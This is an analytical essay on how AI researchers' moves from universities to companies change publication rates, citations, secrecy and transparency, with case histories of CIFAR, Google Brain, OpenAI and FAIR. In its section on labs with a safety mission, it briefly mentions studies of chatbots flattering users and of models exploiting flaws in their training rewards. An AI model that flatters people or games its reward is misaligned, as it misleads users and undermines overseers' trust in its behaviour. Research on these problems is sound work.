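A simple comparison of publication rates at universities and companies can mislead in either direction. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that academics about to leave for industry published 2.09 papers a year, against 3.39 for academics about to change jobs within universities, so part of the gap between the two sectors existed before they moved. By contrast, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found that people about to join the largest technology companies published more than people about to start a tenure-track post, a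 university job that can become permanent.

Researchers who change jobs are unusual, however. If someone gets job offers because of an exceptional result, their output might fall afterwards wherever they worked. Both studies therefore compare people who joined companies with people who started new university jobs, since both groups were willing to move and lost some time moving. But those who chose a company may already have been planning to write fewer papers.

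### Fewer papers, more patents and higher pay

Akcigit and colleagues matched publication records with confidential American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The employment records let them track people who stopped publishing, who would disappear from a study based on papers alone. They compared researchers who left universities between 2004 and 2018 and stayed in industry for at least four years with researchers of the same age and field who changed jobs within academia. They ignored the year just before the move, when people may neglect their work to look for a new job.

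Three years after the move, the researchers who joined companies were publishing 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the academic movers. The drop was 25% in the year of the move and 49% in the next, probably growing gradually because papers begun at the university were still coming out. Their patents rose by 530% over the same period.

The 530% increase in patents is small in absolute terms. People who moved to industry started with only 0.06 patents a year and rose to about 0.4, a gain of about a third of a patent. Over the same move, they went from publishing 2.09 papers a year to about 0.7, a 65% fall, or about 1.4 fewer papers. The patent estimate is also very imprecise because so few of them patented anything. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from a doubling to an eighteenfold rise.

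Much of the fall in papers came from people who published nothing. In a given year, 65% of the researchers published before the move and about 35% did afterwards. Those who still published went from roughly 3.2 papers a year to 2.1. Some of the others had probably left research, since the study counts any employer outside higher education as industry, including banks and hospitals. The overall fall is therefore a poor guide to how much a research scientist who joins a frontier lab will publish.

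The earnings of AI researchers who left for companies rose by 63% relative to the academic movers, compared with 23% for scientists of all kinds who made the same move. But these AI researchers had earned roughly 37% less than the academic movers beforehand, so the increase only brought them about level. Many were probably postdocs or junior staff. A small group receives the huge salaries, as the table shows (in 2015 prices).

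| Annual earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| In industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| In universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | About $1.5 million |

These figures include shares employees had received and options they had cashed in, but not options they still held. The gap grew fivefold in AI, compared with 75% among scientists in general. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, partly because more of them were doctoral students and part-time teachers.

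A move to industry changes the work, the equipment and the prospects as well as the freedom to publish, so the 63% does not isolate the price of giving up publication, as Stern's 25% discount was meant to do. Computing power, as well as pay, probably drew people into companies. From 2017, when Google published the transformer, the share of academics under 40 who left each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share who left for other employers stayed at 2.6%, although many of those employers could also pay more than universities.

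### How a paper leads to a job

Miserocchi and colleagues linked the conference papers of 150,000 computer scientists around the world to their online career profiles. They focused mainly on six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Three years after their PhD, 5% of the researchers who graduated in 2005 worked at one of these companies and 26% had a tenure-track post. For those who graduated in 2020, the figures were 11% and 15%.

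People with more AI papers were more likely to join the six companies. The papers might have impressed employers, or able people might have written more papers and been hired for other reasons. To separate these explanations, the economists used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Luck plays a large part in acceptance decisions. When another leading conference had papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of those that the first had accepted.

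The comparison covers about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and did not yet work at one of the six companies. Accepted and rejected authors were not alike to begin with. The accepted papers typically scored 6.3 out of 10, and the rejected ones 4.0. The economists dealt with this in two steps:

1. They estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the paper's scores and the author's age, education, earlier papers and earlier jobs.
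2. They gave each rejected author a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone who had an 80% chance and was unlucky gets a weight of 4, while someone who had a 10% chance gets 0.11 and hardly counts.

After this, the two groups had the same average age, job history and typical score, though the accepted papers' mean score was still slightly higher (6.5 against 6.2). Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 points. Because the groups were similar, a good part of the increase is plausibly due to the paper itself.

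Among students and postdocs, only men had a lasting gain in hiring at the six companies. Women with an accepted paper instead became about 7 percentage points more likely to get a tenure-track job after one to two years. The records don't show whether the women preferred universities or the companies were less interested in hiring them.

The finding also implies that a company that keeps its own research secret still relies on other people's papers to identify recruits. Smaller employers may lose researchers by letting them publish. Researchers at other companies who published an AI paper were about twice as likely to join one of the six the following year, which fits the idea that papers show rivals who a firm's best scientists are. Among people already at one of the six, those who published were no more or less likely to stay within the group, but this figure doesn't capture moves between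 the six, such as from Google to Meta. Both results are only correlations.

### A thousand missing AI papers

Miserocchi and colleagues then compared people whose first recorded move was to one of the six companies with people who moved to a tenure-track job. They followed both groups from five years before the move to five years after it, counting only papers at 89 leading computer-science conferences. The table shows how the company group had changed after five years, relative to the university group.

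| Each researcher, per year | Before the move | Change after five years | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conference papers | 0.50 | −0.28 | −57% |
| AI papers | 0.21 | −0.10 | −46% |
| Other computer-science papers | 0.28 | −0.18 | −65% |
| Chance of highly cited AI work | 0.8% | +0.4 points | +50% |
| Chance of highly cited work in other areas | 1.5% | −0.4 points | −27% |

"Highly cited" means among the top tenth by citations in the three years after publication. The 50% rise in AI amounts to about four more researchers per thousand publishing such work in a given year. The rise varied from year to year and was too small to distinguish from chance in the third year after the move. Still, people at the six companies published far less AI research without becoming less likely to produce highly cited AI work.

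The economists calculate from these estimates that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing because people chose the six companies over universities, along with 1,978 papers in other areas. The combined total is equivalent to about 10,700 people each publishing 0.28 fewer papers a year. The economists caution that some people may have written unusually many papers to get recruited, which would exaggerate the later fall. Others might have published even more at a university, which would make the estimate too low.

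The limited number of tenure-track posts is another reason for doubt. If the companies had hired nobody, those 10,700 people would have competed for these posts, and many of them, or the people they displaced, would have gone elsewhere. The 1,050 papers are therefore better understood as work that these particular people didn't publish than as work the field would have gained if they had stayed away from companies.

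Within AI, the losses were smallest in language processing, where the companies' data and computing power help most. Outside AI, security and robotics were among the areas that lost most. Outsiders need expertise in both fields to check whether companies' products are safe, so fewer public papers there may matter more than the totals suggest.

### Resources and constraints

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) models how a company can restrict a researcher and still improve their papers. In Yue's model, companies direct people towards profitable work, as they do in the model by Aghion and colleagues, but they also provide data, computing power and engineers, which Aghion and colleagues leave out.

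A researcher in Yue's model has several ideas, each with a scientific value S and a value to the firm F. At a university, they choose the idea with the highest S, and the paper has quality S. At a firm, they choose the idea with the highest F, and the firm's resources multiply the idea's scientific value by R, so the paper has quality R × S.

For example, suppose the best scientific idea always has a scientific value of 10. Half the time it is also the most profitable idea, and the other half the firm prefers an idea with a scientific value of 6.

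| Quality of the paper | University | Firm, R = 1.2 | Firm, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best idea is also the most profitable | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| The firm prefers a lesser idea | 10 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Average | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |

The firm's papers are better on average if R is above 1.25. Even when R is 1.2, the firm produces the best papers, because its restrictions do no harm when scientific and commercial interests coincide. The model therefore predicts that a firm with enough resources will have its largest advantage among the most influential papers. This advantage should be larger at firms with more resources, and researchers should shift towards topics that suit the firm.

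Geoffrey Hinton's work at Google on "distillation", a way to make a small model perform like a large one, shows how the interests of researchers and a company can coincide. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier. Google had a commercial interest in models that need less computing, for example to run on phones, and Hinton's team used its speech and image data to show that the method worked at scale. Their 2015 paper became one of the most influential in the field.

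### One researcher with two employers

To test the model, Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company as employers on the same paper. One was Joelle Pineau, who divided her time between McGill University and Facebook. Her 2018 papers with industry colleagues included one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Her papers with university colleagues included work on cancer treatment in mice and on a smart wheelchair. Yue compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year and adjusted for the university involved and the co-authors' experience.

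At leading AI conferences, papers with a company author averaged 115 citations in five years, while other papers averaged 38. For the same researcher, a paper whose authors all listed only company affiliations received 12% to 44% more citations than one with no company affiliations, depending on the statistical method. Most of the threefold gap therefore reflects which researchers work with companies. The gain would be smaller for a typical joint paper, and only 5% of the papers were wholly corporate.

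The other predictions also held. Company involvement made a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%, a larger effect than in the middle of the citation range. It also changed what people worked on. The same researcher's company papers were about half as likely to be in medicine as their university papers, and about a quarter as likely to be in biochemistry.

The citation gain was more than twice as large at companies with much more research activity than average. Yue regards this as evidence that resources matter, but he measured a company's resources by how much it published that year. A company may publish a lot because it is rich or because it is open, so the result could partly reflect a benefit of openness. Yue's separate estimates for individual companies show a gain of about 30% at Google and positive gains at more than 20 others, but they are too imprecise to settle the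 question.

Yue calls the main result a conditional correlation, because researchers choose which team gets which idea. They may take an idea to a company because the idea needs a lot of computing power. Yue argues that this would favour company papers only if the company's resources made such ideas more valuable, which is an assumption of the model. The gain was similar, about 11%, for papers with at least one earlier collaborator, where the researchers probably chose their team before they had the idea.

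Companies may also hold back their weaker papers, which would raise the average of the rest. Yue finds this unlikely, because companies have more reason to suppress a paper for its commercial value than for its poor science. DeepMind's internal reviews suggest that companies can suppress papers for either reason. A famous company's name may also attract readers to work no better than what the same researchers published at universities.

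### Why the studies disagree about quality

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Those most likely to move were young, highly cited and at leading institutions. According to a model described in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, apparently from the same study, a highly cited researcher five years into their career was 100 times more likely to move the following year than one with average citations who was ten years in.

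That pattern may explain part of the decline. Researchers whom companies recruit at their peak will tend to look less impressive a few years later, wherever they work. An earlier study by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, which Miserocchi and colleagues cite, found that citations rose only temporarily after a move to industry.

The quality of each paper can also rise while a person's total influence falls. If someone publishes 57% fewer papers and each gets 12% to 44% more citations, their total citations fall by 38% to 52%. This calculation is rough because the drop in papers and the rise in citations come from different groups of people. The researchers Yue studied kept their university posts, so they were still free to pursue ideas that didn't interest the company. Someone who leaves a university altogether loses that freedom.

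Miserocchi and colleagues cite a comparison in which academic AI researchers produced more novel work and industry researchers produced more highly cited work. Distillation fits this pattern, since it became famous after Google's researchers applied an existing idea on a larger scale. Yue's model implies that firms will often do this, because they add resources to ideas they chose for another reason. These findings fit together if companies help people carry out large projects but give them less room to look for unusual ones.

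### Open and secretive companies in one average

None of the four studies tests how research culture differs between companies or measures whether a company asked its researchers to share a mission. Moving from a university to a company changes a researcher's pay, computing power, colleagues, choice of project and publication rules all at once, so the estimates combine the effects of these changes.

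The averages may hide large differences between companies. Yue notes that Google and Facebook let their researchers publish much of their work, while Apple and Amazon typically did not, but Miserocchi and colleagues put all four in the same group. If equal numbers of people joined open and secretive companies, an average fall of 57% in papers could mean a fall of 30% at the open ones and 84% at the secretive ones. It could also mean 57% at both, and then publication rules would matter much less than whatever else changes when people leave a university.

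The career profiles name each employer, so researchers could calculate the fall separately for each company. Apple offers a sharper test because it began to let its AI staff publish in December 2016. If existing staff then started to publish more, relative to similar people at Google, the new rule would be the likely cause. Comparing new recruits would be less useful because the rule probably attracted people keener to publish.

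The estimates are also old. Akcigit and colleagues studied moves up to 2018, and Miserocchi and colleagues followed researchers for five years, which implies the same cutoff. Yue had citation counts only for papers from before 2018. These moves and papers predate ChatGPT and the tighter publication rules that followed at labs such as DeepMind. The six companies also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The fall in papers is probably larger today for people who join a frontier lab to work on its main models.

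Researchers who publish fewer papers may not be doing less research. The researchers Akcigit and colleagues followed published 1.4 fewer papers a year but gained about a third of a patent, which would make up the difference only if one patent represented as much research as four papers. The remaining effort may have gone into discoveries that the company kept secret, or into products and management. Public records don't show whether a researcher is making as many discoveries as before or has stopped looking for them. A company could find this out about its own staff by counting internal research reports as well as published papers.

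## Counts of what AI labs publish and leave unpublished

The number of papers a lab publishes depends on how much its researchers discover and how much of that the lab releases. Suppose one lab makes 100 discoveries a year and publishes 80% of them, while another makes 160 and publishes 30%. Outsiders see 80 papers from the first lab and 48 from the second, so the second looks less productive although it discovered more. Paper counts are a fair way to compare how much labs discover only when the labs release similar shares of their work.

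Secrecy can distort a lab's citation average in either direction. Suppose a lab has ten results and that, if published, one would attract 300 citations, another would attract 100, and the other eight would attract 10 each. If the lab publishes everything, its papers average 48 citations. If it publishes only the top two, they average 200. If it keeps those two secret because they are commercially valuable and publishes the rest, the average is 10.

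Databases miss some of the papers that labs release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found no Anthropic papers in the OpenAlex database, so they collected those from the company's website. Their data still seem to lack an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have raised OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters.

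### Companies' falling share of conference papers

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Two studies with other measures found similar timing:

- Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took authors' employers directly from the papers at two conferences. The share that companies and universities wrote together rose from 2018, peaked in about 2020 or 2021 and declined through 2023.
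- Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of papers at ten conferences. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and slipped to 9% in 2022.

The decline therefore began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the secrecy that followed can't have started it.

Companies can publish more papers even as their share falls. The five conferences accepted 5,921 papers in 2020 and 12,026 in 2024. If companies had contributed to 25% of the papers in 2020 and 20% in 2024, their output would still have grown from about 1,480 papers to 2,405. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), four of the five conferences published about 15,500 papers in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2020, so a company would have had to nearly triple its output there to keep its share.

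Counts for a single lab can mislead too. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that the lab was holding back research for competitive reasons. DeepMind's later embargo makes that plausible. But the study's counts also fell for Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, while the number of papers at the five conferences grew by 36%. The universities had no obvious reason to become secretive, so gaps in the database may explain part of DeepMind's fall.

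Company papers also seem to have become better documented. Coakley and colleagues checked for seven items that help others repeat an experiment, including code, data and a description of the hardware. For each item, conference and year, they recorded whether academic or company papers included it more often. Academic papers led in most comparisons until 2017, and company papers have led in most since 2018. Over the whole period, company papers led in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

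The companies' recent lead also doesn't extend to code. In 2024, academic papers at all five conferences were more likely to link to their code, while company papers were more likely to explain how they split their data for training and testing. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research, with code and data that no longer give the company an advantage. If so, company papers are better documented because companies are choosing safer papers to publish, not because they have become more open.

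### Citations and self-citation

Company-funded papers are cited more than others. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data for 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. From 2021, AI papers cited company-funded work more often than expected from its share of publications.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. This comparison is misleading, and the medians are a better guide, because each group had a different threshold for "highly cited". Each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so the threshold was 570 citations for company-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for unfunded ones. The method also favours small groups,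 because doubling the number of similarly cited papers less than doubles the h-index.

The evidence that companies mostly cite one another is weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded work about two percentage points more than average, but by the same measure, papers in the other two groups cited work from their own group even more. Company money also often goes to professors, so these figures describe the influence of funding more than the culture inside company labs.

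### Novelty and the range of methods

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compares conference papers by company and academic teams published between 1995 and 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Academic teams did more novel work, and in 2020 their median novelty score was 2.8 times that of company teams. Both differences remained after adjusting for subfield, team size and seniority.

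A paper gets a higher novelty score when it cites more unusual combinations of works. One high-scoring paper applied a statistical method for handling uncertainty to chest X-rays. A paper introducing a radically new language model design could score low if it cited only familiar papers on language models. The finding therefore shows that academics combine more distant fields, which is only one way to be original.

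Papers by mixed teams of company and academic researchers tended to be highly cited and conventional when the first and last authors, who usually guide a project, both worked for companies. When both were academics, the papers tended to be more novel and less cited. Liang and colleagues conclude that researchers carry their research cultures into joint work. But the lead authors may also have chosen different projects because only some of them had the computing power for large experiments.

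Other research suggests that companies narrow the field. Houssard reviews studies that found AI research, especially by company and mixed teams, was concentrating on fewer tasks and methods. In his own data, mixed teams' research questions were closer to those of companies. But the difference in what papers cite is small. Gnewuch and Ruas found that ten subjects received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers and 72% in unfunded ones.

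This narrowing fits Aghion and colleagues' prediction that companies will neglect ideas far from a product. It could also have happened without any difference in culture. Deep learning, the approach behind today's AI models, began to outperform other methods in about 2012, and it works better with large datasets and more computing power. Companies had more of both, so they would have moved to it sooner even if their researchers had been free to choose.

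### What companies publish about safety

Strauss and colleagues classified about 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers on generative AI as research on safety and reliability. Companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing models before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise once people use AI. They found such topics in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table converts some of their counts into papers per 1,000.

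| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |

Companies publish relatively little on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much as universities on accuracy. Customers quickly notice false answers, so a company gains directly from research on preventing them. The figures are rough because the search relied on keywords, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were classed as safety research.

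Strauss and colleagues blame this pattern on commercial incentives and an ideology that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. Either could produce it, and their counts can't distinguish between them. Companies may also study harms that arise when people use their products but not publish the results. Only the companies have full records of that use, and a paper describing harm could become evidence in a lawsuit.

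Developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and universities can't easily fill the gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found that the typical paper tested a model that scored about 10 points below the best available on a capability index, and that this distance was growing by about 4 points a year.

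### Labs with and without a safety mission

If a mission affects what researchers work on, a lab founded for safety should do more safety research than other labs. The share of its papers that concern safety is a poor test of this, because the mission also affects what it publishes. Suppose a lab produces 20 results on safety and 80 on making models more capable, and publishes 90% of the safety results and 10% of the others. It will release 18 safety papers and 8 others, so safety will make up 69% of its papers but only 20% of its research. Anthropic's policy of publishing safety work and generally withholding capabilities work would raise safety's share of its papers in the same way.

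Counting safety papers avoids this problem, although it favours large labs. DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities. It has never screened staff for a shared belief about AI's dangers as openly as Anthropic has, so a lab can evidently produce a lot of safety research without such open screening. Anthropic's safety work was more influential for its size. The company had only about 62 papers of all kinds, after credit was split with co-authors elsewhere, but its safety research had far more citations than that of any of the universities.

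The labs also do different kinds of safety research. DeepMind did a notable amount of work on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues link to Google's need to sell secure cloud services. Anthropic's best-known papers include studies of flattery by chatbots and of models that exploit flaws in how their training rewards them. These examples fit the idea that a mission directs research towards the model's behaviour. A proper comparison would count safety papers per researcher and adjust for computing power, since Anthropic's staff can experiment on models that few outsiders can match.

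### Transparency scores

Transparency scores measure more directly what a company discloses about its models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items, such as where the training data came from and how much computing power the company used. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a grade for sharing information about safety. The table compares both with the paper counts by Strauss and colleagues, which cover only some of the companies.

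| Company | Papers on generative AI, 2020 to March 2025 | Transparency score, 2025 | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 62 | 46 | B+ |
| Google | 969 | 41 | B− |
| OpenAI | 64 | 35 | B− |
| DeepSeek | Not counted | 32 | D− |
| Meta | 64 (probably too low) | 31 | D+ |
| Mistral | Not counted | 18 | D− |
| xAI | Not counted | 14 | D |

Google published about 15 times as many papers as Anthropic but scored lower on both measures. A lab can let its researchers publish hundreds of papers and still disclose little about its main product. Google and OpenAI both scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and design.

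Releasing a model doesn't guarantee transparency either. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies whose models anyone can download scored higher on average than the other eight, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, while the eight closed companies averaged 35. DeepSeek's openness, which its founder thought would appeal to technical staff, therefore covers its models and methods much more than its data.

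The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of this fall occurred because Wan and colleagues changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them. Changes in rank are more informative, since every company faced the new questions. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025 and OpenAI from second to fifth, while Anthropic rose from fourth to second.

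Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, and more. Companies that prepare their own reports for the index tend to score higher, but in 2025 OpenAI prepared its own and the researchers prepared Anthropic's, so who prepared the report probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. A safety mission may explain part of it. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so customers' demands seem to matter more than a mission across the whole group.

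The Future of Life Institute's grades are weaker evidence about mission. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its ten indicators for information sharing include answering its own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. So a lab whose leaders share the institute's concerns can get a better grade partly because of those beliefs.

### Why the best models don't vindicate secrecy

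Paper counts are a poor guide to who can build the best models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. All three are closed, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. Yet in the count by Strauss and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon alone had published about seven times as many papers as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

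Companies led before they became so secretive, so their lead doesn't show that secrecy produces better research. Liang and colleagues examined a set of notable language and vision models and found that company teams produced 25 of those from 2022 and academic teams produced 2. Many companies still published their methods then, so money and computing power more likely explain the lead. xAI disclosed less than any of the three leaders and ranks behind them, so secrecy isn't enough to put a lab in front, either.

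Cause and effect may also run the other way, with labs becoming secretive because they are ahead. A lab with the best model has the most to lose from disclosure, so it should publish less under the bargain that Gans and colleagues describe.

A secretive lab can also use what others publish. Suppose two labs each make ten different discoveries a year. If one publishes everything and the other nothing, the open lab can build on ten discoveries and the secretive lab on twenty. The secretive lab will probably have the better model, although its researchers discovered no more. If the open lab then stops publishing too, each lab has only ten, whereas both would have had twenty if both had published. Secrecy can therefore raise a lab's ranking even when it slows the whole field.

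## Case histories of five research groups

Because labs build on one another's work, the histories of individual groups can show where an important idea came from and who later profited from it, which paper counts can't. A network of academics in Canada kept working on neural networks while most of the field ignored them. Google's researchers later used neural networks to invent the transformer, and OpenAI used the transformer to build GPT-3. Meta set up its FAIR lab to do open research, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2018 stopped releasing most of its results.

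### Canada's programme on neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In the early 2000s most computer scientists thought little of the method. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded non-profit, to start a programme on it in 2004. The official who recommended projects for funding was a physician by training, and a computer scientist in the same job would probably have turned them down.

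Members kept their university jobs and published as academics normally do. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Ruslan Salakhutdinov among the early members. The programme ran a summer school, which took 28 people in 2005 and now has more than 2,700 alumni. Hinton told CIFAR that he had moved to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute offered him a fellowship.

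In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the leading image-recognition contest. It got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Companies soon hired several of the programme's members. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, the year he stopped directing the programme, according to CIFAR's profile of him. LeCun joined Facebook that December and Salakhutdinov later went to Apple, but Bengio stayed at his university.

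Sandusky wrote this history for CIFAR when Hinton won the Nobel Prize, so it gives the institute a good deal of credit. Hinton had a simpler explanation for the long wait, according to Toronto Life. He believed the idea had always been sound, but computers had been too slow to learn from enough examples. The 2012 result supports him, since the network used a training method known since the 1980s and succeeded largely because of two fast graphics cards and a new collection of 1.2 million labelled images. A Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber, which wasn't part of the programme, had won smaller image contests with similar equipment the year before.

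CIFAR's support and the members' shared belief kept a group working on neural networks, and teaching students to use them, until the hardware was good enough, but they probably didn't supply what had been missing.

### Google Brain and the transformer

Google started its Brain group in 2011, with Ng as a co-founder. Researchers there largely chose their own projects and published freely. Brian Lee, who worked at Brain on machine learning for smell, wrote *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay on his blog Modern Descartes in which he asked why a company would pay for such research. He wrote it in December 2022 and posted it after Google laid him off.

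Lee gives several commercial reasons. Famous researchers helped Google recruit the thousands of machine-learning engineers it needed. He had never considered applying to Apple, because it had so little presence in the field. Some of the free research, including the transformer and Google's own AI chips, also turned out to be very profitable. And researchers could quit and take their knowledge with them, so keeping it out of journals protected Google less than it seemed to.

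He also argues that Google gained when the whole field advanced. Suppose publishing a method costs Google $1 billion in lost advantage but adds $10 billion to the market for AI products. If Google captures 40% of that growth, it comes out $3 billion ahead. But if a single strong competitor captures the other $6 billion, and every dollar it gains costs Google 60 cents of business elsewhere, Google loses another $3.6 billion and would have done better to keep the method secret. Lee thinks OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft created such a competitor. If he is right, Google had a reason to become more secretive even though its researchers wanted the same things as before.

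The transformer is the best-known result of this freedom. Earlier language models mostly read a sentence one word at a time. Jakob Uszkoreit thought a model could instead compare every word with all the others at once, which would let chips do much of the work in parallel. Noam Shazeer overheard him discussing the idea with Ashish Vaswani in a corridor and joined in. The 2017 paper had eight authors. Levy reports in *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here's the Inside Story* that Shazeer was surprised to see his name first on an early draft, so the group seems to have cared little about rank.

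The largest model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips. In Aghion and colleagues' model, freedom suits this kind of early, cheap research. But Brain's own rules don't fully explain the paper, because four of the eight authors worked for other Google research teams. Lee also points out that most early machine-learning researchers had trained in another science and then taught themselves machine learning, which made unusual combinations of ideas more likely. Newer recruits mostly have doctorates in machine learning. Brain's most inventive years may therefore have been partly due to the backgrounds of the people entering the field at the time.

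"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. One had been an intern, and another had left before the paper came out. Five of the other six left within about five years, an attrition rate of roughly 30% a year. Most of the eight founded start-ups.

They already had the freedom to publish, so a lack of it can't explain why they left. Lee attributes much of the wider departure from Brain to a feeling that Google was failing to develop important research. Shazeer, for example, left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026) reports that he returned in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. That sum also paid for technology, so it isn't what Google paid for him alone. He left again in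 June 2026 for OpenAI.

### OpenAI's bet on scale

In 2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In 2018, a year after Google's paper on the transformer, he and his colleagues released OpenAI's first language model based on that design. It had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, and training it took more than 13,000 times as much computation as training the largest model in Google's paper.

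OpenAI disclosed less as its models grew. Anyone could download the 2018 model. For GPT-3, OpenAI published the model's size and the sources of its training data but let outsiders use it only through OpenAI's own service. For GPT-4, it withheld those details too.

Google had invented the transformer and owned more computing power than OpenAI, so resources alone can't explain why it didn't build GPT-3 first. David Luan, who had led engineering at OpenAI before working on language models at Google, attributed this on a 2024 podcast to how Google Brain allocated computing power. It gave researchers credits to spend on computing, so anyone who wanted a giant training run had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own experiments. The freedom to start projects therefore made it hard to concentrate resources on one of them.

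ArnoldIT's *Google* (2023) summarises an essay on why DeepMind, then a separate lab within Google's parent company, didn't build GPT-3 either. The essay gives three reasons: such a model didn't address a specific problem, OpenAI was less academic, and OpenAI saw less risk in the project. Like Luan's account, the essay appeared after it was clear which lab had made the right choice.

Shared beliefs probably mattered too. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research leader, and Dario Amodei expected networks to keep improving as they grew, which many researchers doubted at the time. A lab whose staff held a wide range of views would have found it harder to spend so much on one approach. But concentrating on one approach helps only if it works. OpenAI also spent years on a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's Cube, then disbanded its robotics team.

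Money still mattered. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built it a supercomputer. Google could have afforded the same, but few universities or start-ups could, so many groups may have shared OpenAI's belief but lacked the money to act on it.

Several of GPT-3's main authors, including Tom Brown and Amodei, left soon afterwards to found Anthropic, where they continued to bet on scale. Despite its growing secrecy, OpenAI hired two of the transformer's authors, Łukasz Kaiser in 2021 and Shazeer in 2026. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reported Sam Altman as saying he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's beginnings. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public by then, so Shazeer's move doesn't show that he was indifferent to publishing. Google had also become more secretive, so he may have given up little openness by leaving.

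### FAIR's decline inside Meta

LeCun founded Facebook's AI research lab, FAIR, in 2013. He has said he took the job on condition that the lab published its research and released its code, and that he could keep his professorship in New York. The lab recruited other academics on similar terms, including Joelle Pineau, who kept her post at McGill University and began directing Meta's AI research in 2023, according to Fortune (2025).

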